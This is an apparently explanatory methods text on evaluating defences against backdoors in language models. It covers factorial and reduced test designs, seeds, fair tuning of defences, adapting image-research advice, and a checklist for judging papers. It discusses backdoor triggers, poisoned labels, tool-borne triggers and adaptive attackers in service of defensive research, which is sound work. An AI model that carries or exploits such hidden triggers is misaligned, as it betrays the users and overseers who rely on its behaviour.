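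A study also needs a rule for scoring defences that crash or time out. If a defence fails to finish on ten models and the researchers exclude them, the average covers only the models it could handle. One solution is to count each failure as no protection, using that model's attack success rate without the defence, and to report the number of failures beside the average.

A failed test is most useful when the report explains its limits. Li, Yang and colleagues' detector missed all ten backdoored models when the trigger was a pair of strongly positive words and the payload was a positive label. They also showed that this attack was less precise than it looked, because other positive words activated the backdoor with a median attack success rate of 42%.

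### Halving the number of tests

Five attacks on three models with three seeds produce $5\times3\times3=45$ backdoored models, and nine clean models bring the total to 54. Testing each model with no defence and with each of six defences takes $54\times7=378$ evaluations. This assumes that all six defences work on finished models, since a defence that acts during training would need a new training run each time.

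Starting from one standard attack and one standard model and changing one thing at a time would require the fewest runs, but it can't reveal effects that appear only when two changes occur together, as *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) notes. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) gives an example from ordinary model design. Adding one component to a small language model improved its loss by 0.019, but when averaged over 16 combinations with other changes, the same component had almost no effect.

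Sengupta tested those 16 of the 32 possible combinations, chosen so that each change was present in half of them. This fractional design saves work but mixes some effects together. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) explains that researchers usually choose a fraction in which the effects they care about mix only with complicated interactions that they expect to be small.

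For backdoor defences, a careless choice can produce a badly wrong answer. Take Zeng and colleagues' results for two defences (CROW and RepGuard), two kinds of label (false and correct) and two models (Llama and Qwen). Give the first option in each pair the value $+1$ and the second $-1$, and keep only the four combinations for which

$$x_{\text{defence}}\,x_{\text{label}}\,x_{\text{model}}=+1, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad x_{\text{defence}}\,x_{\text{label}}=x_{\text{model}}.$$

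The four remaining results are:

| Model | Defence | Labels | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | CROW | False | 16% |
| Llama | RepGuard | Correct | 31% |
| Qwen | CROW | Correct | 86% |
| Qwen | RepGuard | False | 87% |

Across all eight combinations, the average ASR is 57.5% for Llama and about 51% for Qwen. In the four tests alone, the averages are 23.5% and 86.5%, which makes Llama seem far easier to protect. This apparent gap arises because each defence fails against one kind of label. Repeating the four tests with more seeds would only make the wrong conclusion look more reliable.

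The researchers should therefore keep all 30 pairs of attack and defence and save work elsewhere. They can first use two seeds instead of three, which leaves 30 backdoored and 6 clean models. They can then test each pair of attack and defence on two of the three models, changing which model they omit. If they number the attacks $a$, the defences $d$ and the models 0 to 2, a simple rule is to omit model $(a+d) \bmod 3$. The number of evaluations is

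$$\underbrace{5\times6\times2\times2}_{\text{backdoored, defended}}+\underbrace{6\times6}_{\text{clean, defended}}+\underbrace{36}_{\text{undefended}}=192,$$

or 51% of the full design. For any attack, two defences always have at least one model in common, because each omits only one of three. The researchers should compare the defences on the models they share, since an average over different models could favour the defence that had the easier ones.

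The table shows this plan and some other ways to cut the full design.

| Design | Models to train | Evaluations | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 54 | 378 | – |
| Two seeds | 36 | 252 | A good estimate of how much training runs differ |
| Two seeds, two models per pair | 36 | 192 | Also, some failures specific to one model |
| One seed | 18 | 126 | Any direct measure of differences between runs |
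| Three attacks | 36 | 252 | Failures against the two missing kinds |
| No clean models | 45 | 315 | Effects of the trigger alone, and harm to clean models |
| No undefended tests | 54 | 324 | Evidence that the attacks worked |

Omitting a model from each pair saves testing time but not training time. It helps most with slow methods, such as the slower of the two detectors in *CSO-LLM*, which takes about 23 hours to test one small language model. Testing 54 such models with it would take more than seven weeks on one processor, compared with 18 hours for the faster detector.

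Using only one seed saves compute but can lead to wrong conclusions. Sengupta first estimated the noise from a single set of runs by assuming that most of the measured effects were zero. Repeating the runs showed that this estimate was about six times too high, and that a fourth change helped in addition to the three that had already stood out. A backdoor study with one seed is more likely to make a different mistake, which is to treat an unusually strong or weak training run as typical.

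With two seeds, the researchers can estimate the typical variation from the difference $d_c$ between the two runs of each combination $c$. For $C$ combinations,

$$s^2=\frac{1}{2C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}d_c^2.$$

This assumes all the combinations vary about equally. Attack success rates often don't, because a rate near 0% or 100% can't vary much. A separate estimate for each attack is less precise but safer.

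### Tuning every defence fairly

Most defences have settings, such as how many neurons to remove or how long to retrain. Abad and colleagues recommend using default settings for every defence or giving each the same tuning effort. They acknowledge that their use of defaults probably underestimated several defences. Defaults can also favour a new method, because its inventors may have chosen them using the same models and attacks that the test uses.

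In the example, each of the six defences gets 20 trial settings and the same limit on computing time. One of the six should be plain retraining, because a new defence that beats only other complicated methods may not be worth using. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) compared 16 removal methods in 288 attack scenarios and found that none of the newer pruning methods improved on the median performance of a 2018 baseline. Two fine-tuning methods stopped attacks better than plain fine-tuning but reduced accuracy on clean inputs more.

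A study must not use the real trigger to tune a defense. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* points out that a defender can then tune only for clean accuracy. This is a problem because the setting that best preserves clean accuracy often does almost nothing.

*CSO-LLM* describes a way to choose a detector's settings for a suspect model. The defender fine-tunes ten copies of the model on clean data and plants a known backdoor in ten others. The defender then chooses the settings that find the most planted backdoors with a false alarm rate below 10%, and applies them to the original model. But if the original already has a backdoor, the "clean" copies may have it too, and correctly detecting it there would count as a false alarm. The defender can reduce this problem by counting only alarms that name the planted backdoor's target label.

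The same idea works for a removal defence. The researchers can plant practice backdoors, at least one with false labels and one with correct labels, using triggers that won't appear in the final test. For each defence, they consider only settings that lower clean accuracy by at most 2 points, choose the one with the lowest average ASR on the practice backdoors, and keep it fixed from then on.

Backdoor studies need separate data for tuning and testing. When Evertz and colleagues leaked 20% of a test set into the fine-tuning data, a model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. Studies should use different backdoored models, as well as different prompts, for tuning and testing, since a defence tuned on one model may work only on that model. Any clean examples used for tuning should count towards the defender's 500 clean examples, because a real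 defender would have no others.

A study that tests a defence should let the attacker tune its settings as well. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) studied image models that many participants train together, and found that the honest participants' training settings affected how well backdoors worked. It recommends testing attacks against well-tuned ordinary training, and testing defences against attackers who tune their own settings in response. Otherwise, a defence may get credit for stopping a badly configured attack, or for protection that well-tuned ordinary training would have provided anyway.

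### Which recommendations from image research still apply

Abad and colleagues make eleven recommendations for research on backdoor defences, based mostly on work with images. Their advice to release code applies unchanged to language models, but researchers also need to publish the test prompts, the sampling settings, and the exact version and instructions of any judge model so that others can reproduce their results.

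They recommend including simple attacks as well as adaptive ones, because a defence that handles a difficult attack can still fail against an easy one. In their tests, a defence that filters the training data left an ASR of 93.8% against the simple BadNets attack. This advice also applies directly to language models, as does the advice to repeat runs, although it's worth repeating the training and the defence separately. Rerunning a defence on the same backdoored model usually takes little compute, and it shows how much of the variation comes from the defence.

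Following the advice to vary attacks by kind, not only by number, requires new categories for language models. For images, Abad and colleagues suggest attacks that are hard to notice in the pixels, the frequencies, the model's activations or its weights. Since text has no pixels, a better set for language models would vary whether the labels are correct, whether the trigger is a word, a style or a topic, and whether the attacker poisoned the data or edited the weights. For agents, it should also include triggers that arrive through a tool.

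Their advice to use datasets of different difficulty also needs to be adapted for language models. Their own datasets ranged from handwritten digits in ten categories to photographs in 1,000. On the photographs, most defences either left a high ASR or destroyed the model's accuracy, and only one consistently avoided both problems. For a language model, a better range runs from choosing a label to writing free text to taking actions, because the number of possible outputs grows at each step.

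Running time is harder to measure for language models because answers vary in length. Researchers should report the time needed to apply a removal defence once separately from the time a runtime defence adds during use, and give the added time both per token and per answer. A defence that barely slows each token but doubles the length of the answers would seem to add little time if measured only per token.

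Testing defences on clean models is just as important for text, but a single accuracy score can miss new refusals and worse free-text answers. Abad and colleagues also propose a public list of baseline results, so that researchers don't need to rerun old methods. For language models, such a list should include the raw outputs so that other researchers can rescore them with a new judge.

### A checklist for judging a paper

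| Check | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Does the conclusion answer the question that the researchers tested? | A detector found planted backdoors, so a model it passes is clean. |
| Did each attack work without the defence? | The defence stopped an attack that had never worked. |
| Did the researchers give the trigger to a clean model? | A phrase that affects any model is a backdoor. |
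| Do the attacks differ in kind? | A defence that stops several rare words stops backdoors in general. |
| Did anyone attack the defence knowing how it works? | The defence will still work once attackers have read the paper. |
| Did the researchers test clean models? | The defence is safe to apply to every model, or a detector's flags are usually right. |
| Did every method get the same tuning budget, without the real trigger? | The new method is better, when it was only better tuned. |
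| Did the researchers repeat the training? | One attack is stronger than another, when one run was lucky. |
| Do the averages include crashes and timeouts? | The defence works on every model, when it finished only on the easy ones. |
| Does the paper name the exact models and the access each side had? | The result applies to a newer model, or to a defender who can't see the weights. |
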